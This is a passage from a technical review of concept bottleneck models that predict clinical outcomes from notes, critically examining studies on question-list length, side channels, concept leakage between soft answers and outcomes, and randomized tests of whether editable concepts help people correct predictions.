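| Infiltrates in both lungs | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| All eight | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Asking for an overall impression of ARDS is close to asking for the outcome itself. That question doesn't account for the whole gain, since pneumonia alone helped more, but the published tables don't show how well the other seven concepts predict on their own.

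The pneumonia answers are also hard to interpret. Compared with expert labels, they had a recall of 0.97 but a precision of 0.56, so the language model must have answered yes for about 69% of patients, when only 40% had pneumonia. The rule that one yes is enough probably contributed to the false positives. The answers measured something broader than pneumonia, and it helped to identify ARDS.

Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are a safer source than the structured data because clinicians wrote them independently of the labeling. But the expert who assigned the labels read the notes, radiology reports and ultrasound reports, so the answers and the labels share a source. This overlap is acceptable for the study's aim of finding past cases in a database. The results don't show that the model would work while a patient is still in intensive care, when no discharge summary exists. The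 researchers list training on time-limited data as future work.

### Did the fuller vocabulary remove the shortcuts?

The researchers suggest that a model with an incomplete vocabulary relies more on shortcuts and on outcome information hidden in its concept values. As evidence that the notes reduced this reliance, they report that mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, rose from 0.08 to 0.21. But they calculated it between the predicted and true diagnoses, so it rises when the predictions improve, whatever the reason.

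Two other measures in the appendix are more informative. The first is how much more a predicted concept value reveals about the diagnosis than the true value does. Its average over the 14 structured concepts rose from 0.012 to 0.020, where lower is better, although the paper treats the two models as similar on this measure. The second is how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about one another, which fell from 0.015 to 0.010. These results are weak evidence that the notes reduced the problem, because the values are all small on a scale from 0 to 1 and the two measures moved in opposite directions. Neither measure covers the eight yes-no answers.

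The intervention results look better than they are because the researchers tested only patients the fuller model had misclassified, and changed the three concepts that had fixed the most errors when changed singly. Setting those three to their true values corrected 18 of the 22 missed cases and 45 of the 55 false alarms. When the researchers also shifted the remaining concepts according to their correlations with those three, the model classified all 77 patients correctly.

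But a doctor doesn't know in advance which predictions are wrong, and the researchers don't report how many correct predictions the same changes would have made wrong. In the model without notes, replacing the three concepts with their averages over all patients fixed 40 of 46 false alarms, as many as replacing them with the true values did. An average contains no information specific to the patient, so many of these errors evidently disappeared just because the prediction shifted. In one case study, the researchers fixed a false alarm by changing the answer about the overall impression of ARDS from yes to no, which amounts to giving the model the diagnosis.

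### How many questions can people handle?

A longer list may reduce the distortion that omissions cause in a formula, but somebody has to answer and check the added questions. A clinician at the bedside can answer ten, as the kidney team proposed, but probably not 105. An auditor would also have more than ten times as many answers to check.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They showed 125 people recruited online photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Some participants got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which ones they could see in each photograph, and used a weighted formula to guess which of four labels a model had predicted. Others got example photographs instead of concepts.

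| Concepts | Share of the concepts present that people recognized | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |

People with 32 concepts took longer over each photograph but spent less time on each concept (about 1.4 seconds, versus 2.2 for people with eight), which may be why they missed more. But they guessed the model's prediction about as well as the others did, and participants who saw only examples did nearly as well, at 60.0%. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked which length people preferred, given that longer explanations matched the model more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64.

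The researchers recommend keeping lists under 32 items. That is a reasonable warning against lists of hundreds, but the study doesn't establish 32 as a threshold, because it was the longest list in the recognition test and recognition had already dropped at 16. The participants were also laypeople looking at photographs. A clinician who knows the patient may answer familiar questions faster and more accurately.

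### How many does the prediction need?

McInerney and colleagues found that their 105 questions about chest x-ray reports weren't enough for the best possible predictions. When they removed questions from the fitted model at random, they saw that performance was still rising as the number kept approached 105, so they expected more questions to help. When they instead removed the questions with the smallest coefficients first, the model with soft answers still lost performance gradually, which suggests that many questions each contributed a little.

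This test probably exaggerates the need for a long list. The researchers removed the questions after training, and refitting the regression to the remaining ones could have recovered some of the loss. The 105 questions also had to serve 12 labels. For readmission, death in hospital and phenotypes, going beyond ten diagnosis codes had hardly helped. The right number depends on the outcome and on how well the questions are chosen, so it makes sense to plot performance against the length of the list and stop where another question adds little.

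*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar procedure. A neural network turns text or images into numbers, and a sparse autoencoder breaks those numbers into tens of thousands of patterns, few of which are active at once. A conventional classifier trained on the same network acts as the teacher. In each round, the program finds the inputs where predictions from the current short list of patterns differ most from the teacher's. It looks for patterns in the parts of those inputs that the teacher uses but the short list does not, then adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. It stops when the short list is nearly as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

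The method also works on text. On a dataset of news topics, about 94 patterns gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear model with more than 31,000. On a dataset of sentences from medical abstracts, 100 patterns gave 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for a linear model with nearly 26,000. The final model can also vary how many patterns it uses, taking them in the order the program found them and stopping when its confidence is high enough. A hospital could do the same with yes-no questions, asking the later ones only about patients whose risk is still unclear.

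Unlike questions, the patterns are described only after they are selected, using the texts that activate them most. Stammer and colleagues tested such descriptions by having a language model use them to predict how strongly each pattern would activate on new texts. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.47 for news and 0.53 for medical abstracts, so the descriptions fit only partly. The list also copies any shortcut the teacher uses. And 94 patterns are far too many for a bedside score, even though sorting news by topic is simpler than predicting a complication from a long note.

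### Letting information bypass the questions

A side channel allows a model to keep a short list without giving up accuracy. It passes extra information from the note to the prediction without going through any concept. The kidney formula, for example, could get one more term:

log-odds = b0 + 1.05·(chronic kidney disease) + 0.91·(major surgery) + ... + r(note)

Here r(note) is a number that a neural network computes from the whole text. In practice, adding it would mean refitting the other coefficients. If r(note) is 2 for a patient, it multiplies the odds by 7.4, and nobody can tell from the model what in the note produced that value.

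Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish a readable formula from readable inputs. In their extreme example, a linear model has a side channel that contains the predicted outcome, so the arithmetic is easy to follow but doesn't explain the prediction. They propose measuring a model's dependence on its side channel by replacing the channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the case, then counting how many predictions stay the same.

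In their tests on photographs of faces and handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even when the concepts contained everything needed for the task. Combining the concepts with a simple formula can increase this reliance. For example, if the risk is high only when exactly one of two findings is present, a weighted sum of the two yes-no answers can't express that rule, so the model uses the side channel to combine them.

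Debot and Marra then added a penalty for predictions that change when the channel is switched off. For a linear model that predicted whether a face looked young, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair. Accuracy will fall more when important concepts really are missing.

A side channel can also carry information that the concepts already contain, as *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out. The coefficient for kidney disease would then represent only part of the disease's weight in the prediction. The rest would be in r(note), which would not change if a doctor corrected the answer about kidney disease. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by modeling the concepts and the side channel together,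 so that correcting a concept also shifts the side-channel values that usually go with it. The paper reports better predictions than competing methods and interventions that still work, but the side channel's contents remain unnamed.

For a model of clinical notes, a side channel may be most useful during development. If r(note) is large for certain patients, a clinician can read those patients' notes to look for the missing question. The team can remove the channel once the list of questions is good enough.

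### ShifaMind's 160 concepts

Another way around the limit is to widen the bottleneck by giving each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, but a reader can't inspect such a list directly. In *SHIFAMIND*, Sved and Lu (2026) set out to change the bottleneck's form rather than its width. Their model assigns 50 common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from 113,918 admissions in MIMIC-IV. Its concepts are 160 words and abbreviations, chosen so that every code has at least one related concept and each concept appears in at least 1% of a sample of notes. Some are findings or treatments, such as "fever" and "insulin", while others, such as "chest" and "elevated", mean little alone. A rule-based program that recognizes negation supplied the training labels and marked about 25 concepts as present in the average note.

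For each of the 160 concepts, the network collects information from the note into a set of 768 numbers. It averages the 160 sets into one, scales each number by a factor between 0 and 1, and predicts the codes from the result. The scaling factors depend partly on a summary of the whole note. A separate part of the network gives each concept a score from 0 to 1 for clinicians to inspect, but the network doesn't use these scores to predict the codes, so changing the score for "fever" from 0.9 to 0 wouldn't change any predicted code.

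The table compares ShifaMind with the strongest conventional coding model tested and with a plain bottleneck that predicts from the 160 scores alone. It also includes a version of ShifaMind that uses the summary of the whole note instead of the information collected for each concept. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the 50 codes.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LAAT, a conventional coding model | 0.711 | 0.947 |
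| ShifaMind | 0.712 | 0.942 |
| ShifaMind with the whole-note summary instead | 0.689 | 0.936 |
| Plain bottleneck | 0.164 | 0.699 |

ShifaMind matches the conventional model, but it does nearly as well without the concept step, so most of its accuracy doesn't depend on the concepts. Its 768 unnamed numbers can hold a lot of information that none of the named concepts describe.

The plain bottleneck's AUC of 0.699 is suspiciously low. The vocabulary contains "gout", "copd" and "insomnia", and the 50 codes include all three conditions, so even a simple formula should predict those codes well from accurate scores. Poor training seems a more likely explanation than 160 scores holding too little information. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a bottleneck with readable inputs has to lose this much performance.

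Sved and Lu also report that ShifaMind scores higher than the plain bottleneck on three measures of interpretability. Two of these count correctly predicted diagnoses, which favors the more accurate model. In a better test, they hid the words for the concepts most closely related to a diagnosis. Across 917 pairs of notes and diagnoses, the probability of that diagnosis fell by 0.134 on average, while the probabilities of the other diagnoses in the same note fell by 0.020. This shows that the predictions depend on relevant words, but the same could be true of a model without concepts. The researchers caution that they haven't validated the 160 parts of the network as detectors of the concepts they are named after.

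### Different lists that predict equally well

Even if a short list predicts well without a side channel, other lists may do just as well. In the kidney study, the second and third lists predicted about equally well for the later patients, although half their topics differed. BC-LLM's spread over similar questions about smoking is a milder case, because those questions differ mainly in wording.

Statisticians call the set of models with nearly the same performance a Rashomon set. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the HACHI team, trains several image models at once and penalizes them for having similar concept values. The models are about equally accurate but rely on different concepts. An expert can then choose the model whose reasoning seems soundest and look more closely at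 cases where the models disagree.

*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents a method for finding alternative concepts without any concept labels. The method samples many possible models, discards the inaccurate ones, and selects a small group that differ as much as possible. In a test on artificial data with seven valid sets of three concepts, the best versions found six of the seven among 20 proposals. Versions that measured diversity or selected for it differently found only one, so the search can miss most of the alternatives.

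The researchers also used vital signs from MIMIC-III, recorded at 2,252 points in time. They defined five concepts, which were whether heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level had each crossed a danger threshold. The outcome was positive when at least two had. Without being given the concepts, the program recovered four of the five and missed blood pressure.

This is a fairly easy test, because the outcome followed exactly from five concepts that were simple cutoffs on the inputs. Questions about clinical notes have no such cutoffs to find. The more useful idea for notes is that an expert can keep a proposed concept that makes sense, and the program then searches for others that complete it. But when Brown and colleagues fixed breathing rate this way, the program found only one or two of the other four concepts. They also didn't test the procedure with real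 experts.

A clinician choosing between equally predictive lists can reasonably prefer the one with clearer questions or more reliable answers, but that doesn't mean the conditions it asks about cause the outcome. If one list contains chronic kidney disease and another contains diabetes and high creatinine, and both predict equally well, we can't tell from the predictions which of these conditions damages the kidneys.

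Putting all the questions in one formula wouldn't settle it either. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* explains that a researcher estimating a factor's total effect should adjust for common causes of the factor and the outcome, but not for the steps through which the factor affects the outcome. Suppose major surgery harms the kidneys mainly through blood loss. A formula with accurate answers about both would give most of the weight to blood loss and make major surgery look almost harmless, even though choosing a smaller operation would avoid that blood loss.

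## Can the answers carry information that the questions do not state?

A side channel passes extra information to the prediction through its own term, so a reader can see that it exists. Answers to ordinary concept questions can also carry extra information, but the formula does not show it. Suppose a language model reads these two invented notes and gives the probability that the answer to "Does the note mention the patient having sepsis?" is yes.

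> 64-year-old woman for hernia repair. Walks two miles a day. No fever, no sign of infection.

> 64-year-old woman for hernia repair. Frail, on home oxygen, lost 10 kg since spring. No fever, no sign of infection.

The correct answer is no for both women, but the model gives 0.05 for the first and 0.35 for the second, because the second looks much sicker and sepsis is more common in very sick patients. This is concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information about the outcome that its wording does not express. It is a different fault from the data leakage in the brain-injury study.

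Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients like these, none of them with sepsis. Half get an answer of 0.05 and have a 5% risk of kidney injury, and half get 0.35 and have a 15% risk. A logistic regression on this one question gives a coefficient of 4.0, or an odds ratio of 56. A reader would conclude that sepsis greatly raises the risk of kidney injury, although nobody in the data had it. The coefficient measures how sick the patients looked. With hard answers, every patient would get a 0 and the coefficient could not be estimated.

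### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, created much the same situation with images of handwritten digits. Their model predicted whether a digit was odd or even using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct answer to both questions was always no. A model that used only the correct answers could therefore do no better than guess, with 50% accuracy.

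They trained one network to answer the two questions, without showing it which digits were odd. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict whether each digit was odd or even from the first network's soft answers. The second network got 69% of the test digits right.

The first network was never trained on 4s or 5s, so its soft answers to "is a 4" and "is a 5" can't have had much to do with those digits. The answers still varied from image to image, and the variation followed the main way in which the images differed (correlations of −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5"). That one dimension is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

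A language model has learned what sepsis is, so this is an extreme case. But the researchers found the same effect with meaningless concepts, which they made by dividing the images at random according to their pixel values. With 100 such concepts, soft answers predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy and hard ones with 78%. Even hard answers can predict well if there are enough meaningless questions, so good predictions don't show that the questions are sensible.

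### Why joint training makes leakage worse

The digit experiment used sequential training, in which the first network is not trained on the outcome. Joint training encourages leakage. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains this with a model that has to tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the correct answers don't help to distinguish them. But the network can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and do the reverse for dogs. This barely lowers concept accuracy and makes the final prediction much better, so joint training favors it.

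Havasi and colleagues reduced λ, the weight on concept accuracy, from 1 to 0.01 when training on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. The share of photographs with all 112 concepts predicted correctly fell from 47.7% to 0.1%, while the share with the species predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 82.1%.

Leakage can also make up for a missing question. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the outcome was positive when at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Correct answers to those two allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its values for the two concepts also contained information about the third fact.

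A language model that annotates the notes separately is not trained to improve the prediction, so training does not push it to put extra information into its answers. HACHI's published annotation prompt contains only the questions and the notes, and doesn't name the outcome. This should reduce leakage, but the language model still reads the whole note before it answers, as it did for the frail woman, so its answers may reflect other details in the note. HACHI's search also brings back some of the pressure of joint training, because it keeps the candidate question with the highest AUC. This favors questions whose answers happen to reflect general severity.

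Image studies give mixed evidence on whether machine annotation leaks less than human annotation. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures leakage on a scale from 0 to 1 by testing how much better a model's concept values predict the outcome than the true values do, starting with the least relevant concepts. On photographs of faces, where the outcome was gender, a network trained on a vision-language model's yes-no answers scored 0.99, and one trained on human labels scored 0.41. On birds, the scores were 0.02 and 0.10, respectively.

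### Measuring the extra information

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the model's answers give about the outcome when the true answers are already known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

Here y is the outcome, c the true answers, ĉ the model's answers, and H the average uncertainty that remains about the outcome. In the invented hospital, the true answer is no for everyone, so we know only that the risk is 10%, and H is 0.325 (using natural logarithms). If we also know the soft answers, the risk is 5% for half the patients and 15% for the rest, and H falls to 0.311. The leakage is the difference, 0.014, which looks small for a threefold difference in risk.

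To estimate leakage, a researcher trains one classifier on the true answers and another on both the true and predicted answers, then compares their errors. Makonnen and colleagues tested this method on simulated data with a controlled amount of leakage. The estimates usually moved in the right direction, but they depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which is impossible in theory. In a preliminary test of joint training, leakage fell as λ rose, as expected. The main obstacle to using the method on clinical notes is that it needs true answers, so experts would have to annotate many notes.

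Other tests remove the meaning of the concepts and check whether the model still works. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, the researchers shuffled the concept labels before training, which should have reduced accuracy to chance. Accuracy fell to chance or close to it for a model with hard concepts, but a model whose concept values are scores for how well an image matches a phrase stayed almost as accurate as before. *CBM-Bench* (2026), which also uses images, likewise reports almost no leakage with hard concepts and consistently more with soft ones.

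A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its predictions. One model in *Measuring What Matters* scored close to zero because it predicted the label from the image and didn't need its concepts.

Hard answers can also leak information. If a language model wrongly answers yes to sepsis mostly for patients who go on to develop kidney injury, those errors carry information about the outcome, which is leakage by Makonnen and colleagues' definition. Rounding turns both 0.05 and 0.35 into no, but it still separates 0.45 from 0.55.

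### What CHiLL lost with hard answers

McInerney and colleagues fitted their formulas with soft answers and with hard ones. The table shows how much lower the AUC was with hard answers. The last column includes their two extra questions, about chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening.

| Task | Diagnosis-code questions only | With the two extra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phenotypes | 0.054 | 0.050 |
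| Readmission | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Death in hospital | 0.052 | 0.088 |

For the x-ray labels, which used the radiologist's questions, the AUC fell by 0.060.

McInerney and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model's uncertainty is useful, and it may be. If a note reads "possible pneumonia", 0.5 is a better answer than 0 or 1. Soft answers also preserve differences between patients that a cutoff can remove. If Flan-T5 gives nearly every patient more than 0.5 on some question, the hard answers are almost all yes and provide very little information for the regression.

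The other explanation is leakage, and the results for death in hospital make it hard to dismiss. The two extra questions raised the AUC by 0.054 with soft answers but, judging by the losses in the table, by only 0.018 with hard ones, so about two thirds of their benefit depended on the exact probabilities. A probability for "Is the condition life-threatening?" can rank patients by their apparent risk of death much more finely than a yes or no can.

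An expert could separate the two explanations by picking out notes where the answer is clearly no, such as those of the two women with hernias. If soft answers still predict the outcome within this group, they contain something other than uncertainty about the question. The group has to exclude doubtful notes, because a patient with "possible pneumonia" may have pneumonia, and a reference label of no would make useful uncertainty look like leakage.

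An easier test would copy the digit experiment. The researcher asks about a condition that none of the patients has, such as malaria in a hospital that never treats it, and checks whether the soft answers predict kidney injury. Experts only need to confirm that there are no cases. CHiLL's comparison includes neither test, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was useful uncertainty.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep the uncertainty without the leakage by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off. A similar approach with a language model is to ask it the same question 100 times and count the yeses. If it answers yes 35 times for the frail woman and five times for the other, the counts still leak information that the question does not state.

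### HACHI's yes-no questions and its prompt

Feng and colleagues define concepts as yes-no questions and write that they instruct the language model to answer yes or no. But in the annotation prompt they published, from the first round of the brain-injury study, they ask for "a probability from 0 to 1", and their sample answers are 0, 1 and 0.5. They don't say whether they rounded the answers before fitting the formulas. Their code is public, so a hospital could check before using a formula.

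Whether the answers were probabilities or plain 0s and 1s matters because the team proposes that clinicians answer the questions by hand. Suppose the answers in the kidney study were probabilities that averaged 0.9 when the correct answer was yes and 0.1 when it was no (these averages are invented). The coefficient of 1.05 for chronic kidney disease applies to a change from 0 to 1, but patients with and without the disease would differ by only 0.8 on average, which changes the log-odds by 0.84. A doctor's yes would then multiply the odds by 2.9 compared with a no, although the difference in the data would be closer to a factor of 2.3.

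The baseline would also shift. For a patient with none of the ten findings, the language model would answer each question with about 0.1, and a doctor would answer each with 0. Because the ten coefficients add up to 5.17, the doctor's answers would give log-odds 0.52 lower than the language model's, which makes the predicted odds about 40% lower.

Those two errors would occur even without leakage. If the soft answers also carried severity, replacing them with a doctor's zeros would remove that information, and the formula might rank patients less well than the published AUCs suggest. Havasi and colleagues found a similar effect in a test on MIMIC-III vital signs, where the models predicted a score that warns of deterioration. Supplying the true concept values made the predictions of soft sequential and joint models worse, but improved those of models with hard concepts. Their models used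 a small neural network in the second stage, which can use leaked information more flexibly than a linear formula.

If doctors will enter yes or no, it seems best to fit the formula to answers rounded to yes or no from the start and accept a lower AUC, although rounding doesn't correct ordinary annotation errors.

### Questions that restate the outcome

"Is the patient at risk of death?" is a different problem, because its wording states what the answer contains. Rounding the answer to yes or no doesn't help. Flan-T5's direct predictions of death in hospital had a slightly higher AUC than the CHiLL formula with all its questions. A formula with that soft answer as its only input would have the same AUC as the direct predictions, because a single positive coefficient doesn't change the order of the patients. But a reader would learn from it only that patients tend to die when the language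 model predicts they will.

Other questions come close to this, such as the one about an overall impression of ARDS. Even the kidney model's question about "major or high-risk" surgery is partly a request for a risk estimate.

McInerney and colleagues recommend questions that correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it, and whose answers a person can easily verify in the record. A question about whether the heart is enlarged probably qualifies, but one about the risk of death doesn't, because its answer is a prediction. They add that clinicians may still not check verifiable answers, and that unchecked answers may bias them.

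Another limit is that the remedy works much better with hard answers than with soft ones. A doctor can open the frail woman's note and confirm that she doesn't have sepsis, but can't confirm from it that 0.35 is the right number.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only its concepts will often predict poorly, and people who need accurate predictions won't want it. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a user changes when correcting a concept.

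The main demonstration used the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. A model limited to those 22 identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, and a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3%. To keep the second model responsive to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga penalized its wrong predictions after setting all 22 concepts to their true values. The second model's concept predictions were about as accurate as the first model's, and correcting them improved its species predictions.

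The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the limited model trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage does not always make corrections useless, but much weaker evidence that the second model is as readable as the first, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The second model was right about 26 percentage points more often, so they must have disagreed on at least a quarter of the photographs. A reader who looked only at the named concepts would often miss what decided the prediction.

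Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. This seems wrong for a linear formula with hard answers. The coefficients and answers account for the whole prediction, even a bad one, though they can't fully explain the patient's outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, which is fair.

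Havasi and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga both want to make up for missing concepts. Havasi and colleagues do this by combining hard concepts with a side channel that users can leave out when they need a complete explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga counts a side channel as a form of leakage, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. They mainly disagree about whether a model becomes less interpretable when unnamed information affects its predictions. Havasi and colleagues think it does, while Espinosa Zarlenga considers the claim untestable until its supporters define interpretability in a way that would let experiments contradict the claim.

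Soft answers to ten questions don't meet Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage. The frail woman's 0.35 combines the answer about sepsis with a hint of severity, so a doctor who corrects the answer to 0 also removes the hint.

The defense also leaves out shortcuts, such as a model's reliance on how a hospital writes its notes. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks. They are harder for a hospital to set aside. For example, the reviewers of the brain-injury model could not have noticed the leaked scan results if an unnamed number had carried them.

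Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to detect missing questions, which both sides could accept. If soft answers predict much better than hard ones, the list may lack a relevant question, and experts can look for it. In the invented hospital, someone who compared the notes whose answers were 0.05 and 0.35 would soon notice the home oxygen and the weight loss. The team could then ask about frailty directly and round the sepsis answers to yes or no.

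## Do yes-no questions help people judge and correct a prediction?

A doctor can check a yes-no answer against the note, but this protects patients only if doctors do check, notice errors and act on them. Researchers often call a concept bottleneck model interpretable without saying which of these steps they have tested. "Interpretable" covers at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

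| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People can read the model | Given the answers and coefficients, they can work out the prediction for a new patient and how it would change if one answer changed |
| People find its concepts plausible | Experts who don't know where the concepts came from rate them above those of other models |
| People can spot its errors | Shown a mixture of right and wrong answers, they change the wrong ones and leave the others alone |
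| People decide better with it | In a randomized comparison, people who see the concepts make more correct decisions than people who see only the prediction |

The comparison group in the last row matters because, if that group gets no help, any gain may come from the prediction and not from the concepts. What people say about a system also doesn't reliably predict how they use it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians trusted some versions of an AI system less than a standard score, yet were more likely to agree with the AI's advice.

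### A readmission model and four clinicians

In one test of BC-LLM, Feng and colleagues measured both prediction and plausibility. A hospital's data science team had a model that predicted readmission for heart-failure patients from lab results and flowsheets, the charts where staff record routine measurements. Its AUC was 0.60, and the team wanted to know whether discharge summaries would add useful information. The new model's inputs were the old model's risk prediction and four concept questions for BC-LLM to find. The researchers trained it on 1,000 patients and tested it on 500 others.

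The AUC rose from the old model's 0.60 to 0.64, which is still low. Feng and colleagues call this substantially better, but the 95% interval, from 0.58 to 0.70, includes 0.60. If both models ranked the same 500 patients, an interval for the difference would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

Four clinicians then rated 23 concepts and features for relevance to readmission, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The list combined BC-LLM's concepts, those of the other search methods, and the old model's top features, in random order and without source labels. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's averaged more than 2.1.

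This is reasonable evidence that these four people found BC-LLM's questions more relevant, but weak evidence about clinicians in general. A gap of 0.4 arises if each clinician rates four concepts out of ten one step higher, and the paper gives no margin of error. The researchers rewrote the old model's features as questions to disguise them, but the results included "What are the patient's lab results for Lactate Dehydrogenase?" A clinician could easily tell this from a yes-no question, and it is hard to judge how relevant a lab test is without knowing whether the result was high.

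The main limitation, which more raters would not remove, is that the clinicians rated only the wording of the questions. They did not see the coefficients, the language model's answers or a prediction for any patient, so their ratings can't show that the weights are sensible or that a doctor would notice a wrong prediction. In CHiLL, the radiologist found odd coefficients on plausible questions. The clinicians would probably have given the leaked question about a brain bleed a 3.

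Two larger surveys also asked clinicians which explanations they preferred, but did not test whether the explanations improved their decisions. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, asked 28 clinical experts to rate explanations of a model that predicts the risk of psychosis from interview transcripts. On a five-point scale of interpretability, charts of symptom areas averaged 3.71 and charts of single words 2.18. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians about four ways of explaining a model that uses intensive-care admission notes to predict death in hospital.

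A plausible explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong. A senior doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026) said that, given a plausible explanation, "I would have to rethink". Rethinking helps if the prediction is right, but a wrong prediction could lead a doctor away from a correct judgment.

### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

The best evidence on errors and decisions comes from two randomized experiments in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

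Each model used six concepts. Those for the emails included "time pressure" and "operational tone", which leave room for interpretation, while those for the birds were visible features such as a striped chest. The researchers assigned each person to one of four levels of support:

- no help
- the model's predicted label
- the label and the six concepts, colored blue if the model had detected them and gray if not
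- the same display, but with concepts that the person could switch on or off, after which the model recomputed its label

Each person classified ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of these items and wrong about two. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
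| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Editable concepts, leaving out people who never edited | No material change | 86% |

People classified the emails better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but neither showing the concepts nor making them editable gave a significant overall gain over the label alone. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people with fixed concepts classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people with only the label.

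With the sparrows, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, while people who saw only the label did not. But people who saw concepts did not do significantly better than people who saw only the label (82% and 83% against 79%).

The experiments also show how well people spot errors. In the sparrow task, people switched 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they switched 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. So people could tell wrong values from right ones to some extent, but they left most of the wrong values unchanged in both tasks.

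Some of the apparent mistakes with the emails may be defensible, because people can disagree about the right label. When two of the researchers labeled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% for the birds but only 74% for the emails. A vaguely worded question about a clinical note would lead to similar disagreement.

### Did editing help, or did more careful people edit?

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). Excluding those 30 raises accuracy in the sparrow task from 83% to 86%, which is only just significantly better than the 79% for label-only support (p = 0.049). With everyone included, the difference is not significant.

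Leaving people out because of what they did during the experiment undoes the benefit of random assignment. Those who edited may have been more motivated, while the label-only group still included its unmotivated members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference with the emails. Their argument is fair but not decisive, since extra effort may help less when the concepts are vague.

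The figures suggest that self-selection played a part. If the whole group averaged 83% and the editors 86%, the 30 who never edited must have averaged about 77%. People who saw the same display without the option to edit averaged 82%, so the 30 were probably less careful or less skilled than average. If so, removing them would have raised the group's score even if editing did nothing. Thirty people are too few to be sure. A better test would compare everyone who had the option to edit with everyone who didn't, in a larger sample.

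Editing was also associated with slightly lower agreement that the system could beat a novice, one of eight items about trust. Again leaving out the people who never edited, median agreement on a seven-point scale was 3.5 for the emails, against 4 with the label alone, and 4 against 5 for the sparrows. Overall trust did not differ significantly. Somewhat lower trust may be appropriate for a model that is wrong one time in five.

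### Would clinicians do the same with notes?

People correct clear concepts more reliably than vague ones, and many people ignore an editing feature. Both findings probably apply to clinicians. A clinician with patients waiting has less time to use such a feature than a paid volunteer does.

The size of the effects may differ for clinicians. The participants were laypeople doing a short task with two possible labels, while a clinician has training, knows the patient, and may have to choose among several treatments. Checking for a striped chest takes a glance, but a clinician may have to read a long note to check for heart failure. A sparrow's species is also visible in the photograph, whereas kidney injury after surgery hasn't happened yet when the model predicts it, so the doctor can check the model's answers but not yet its prediction.

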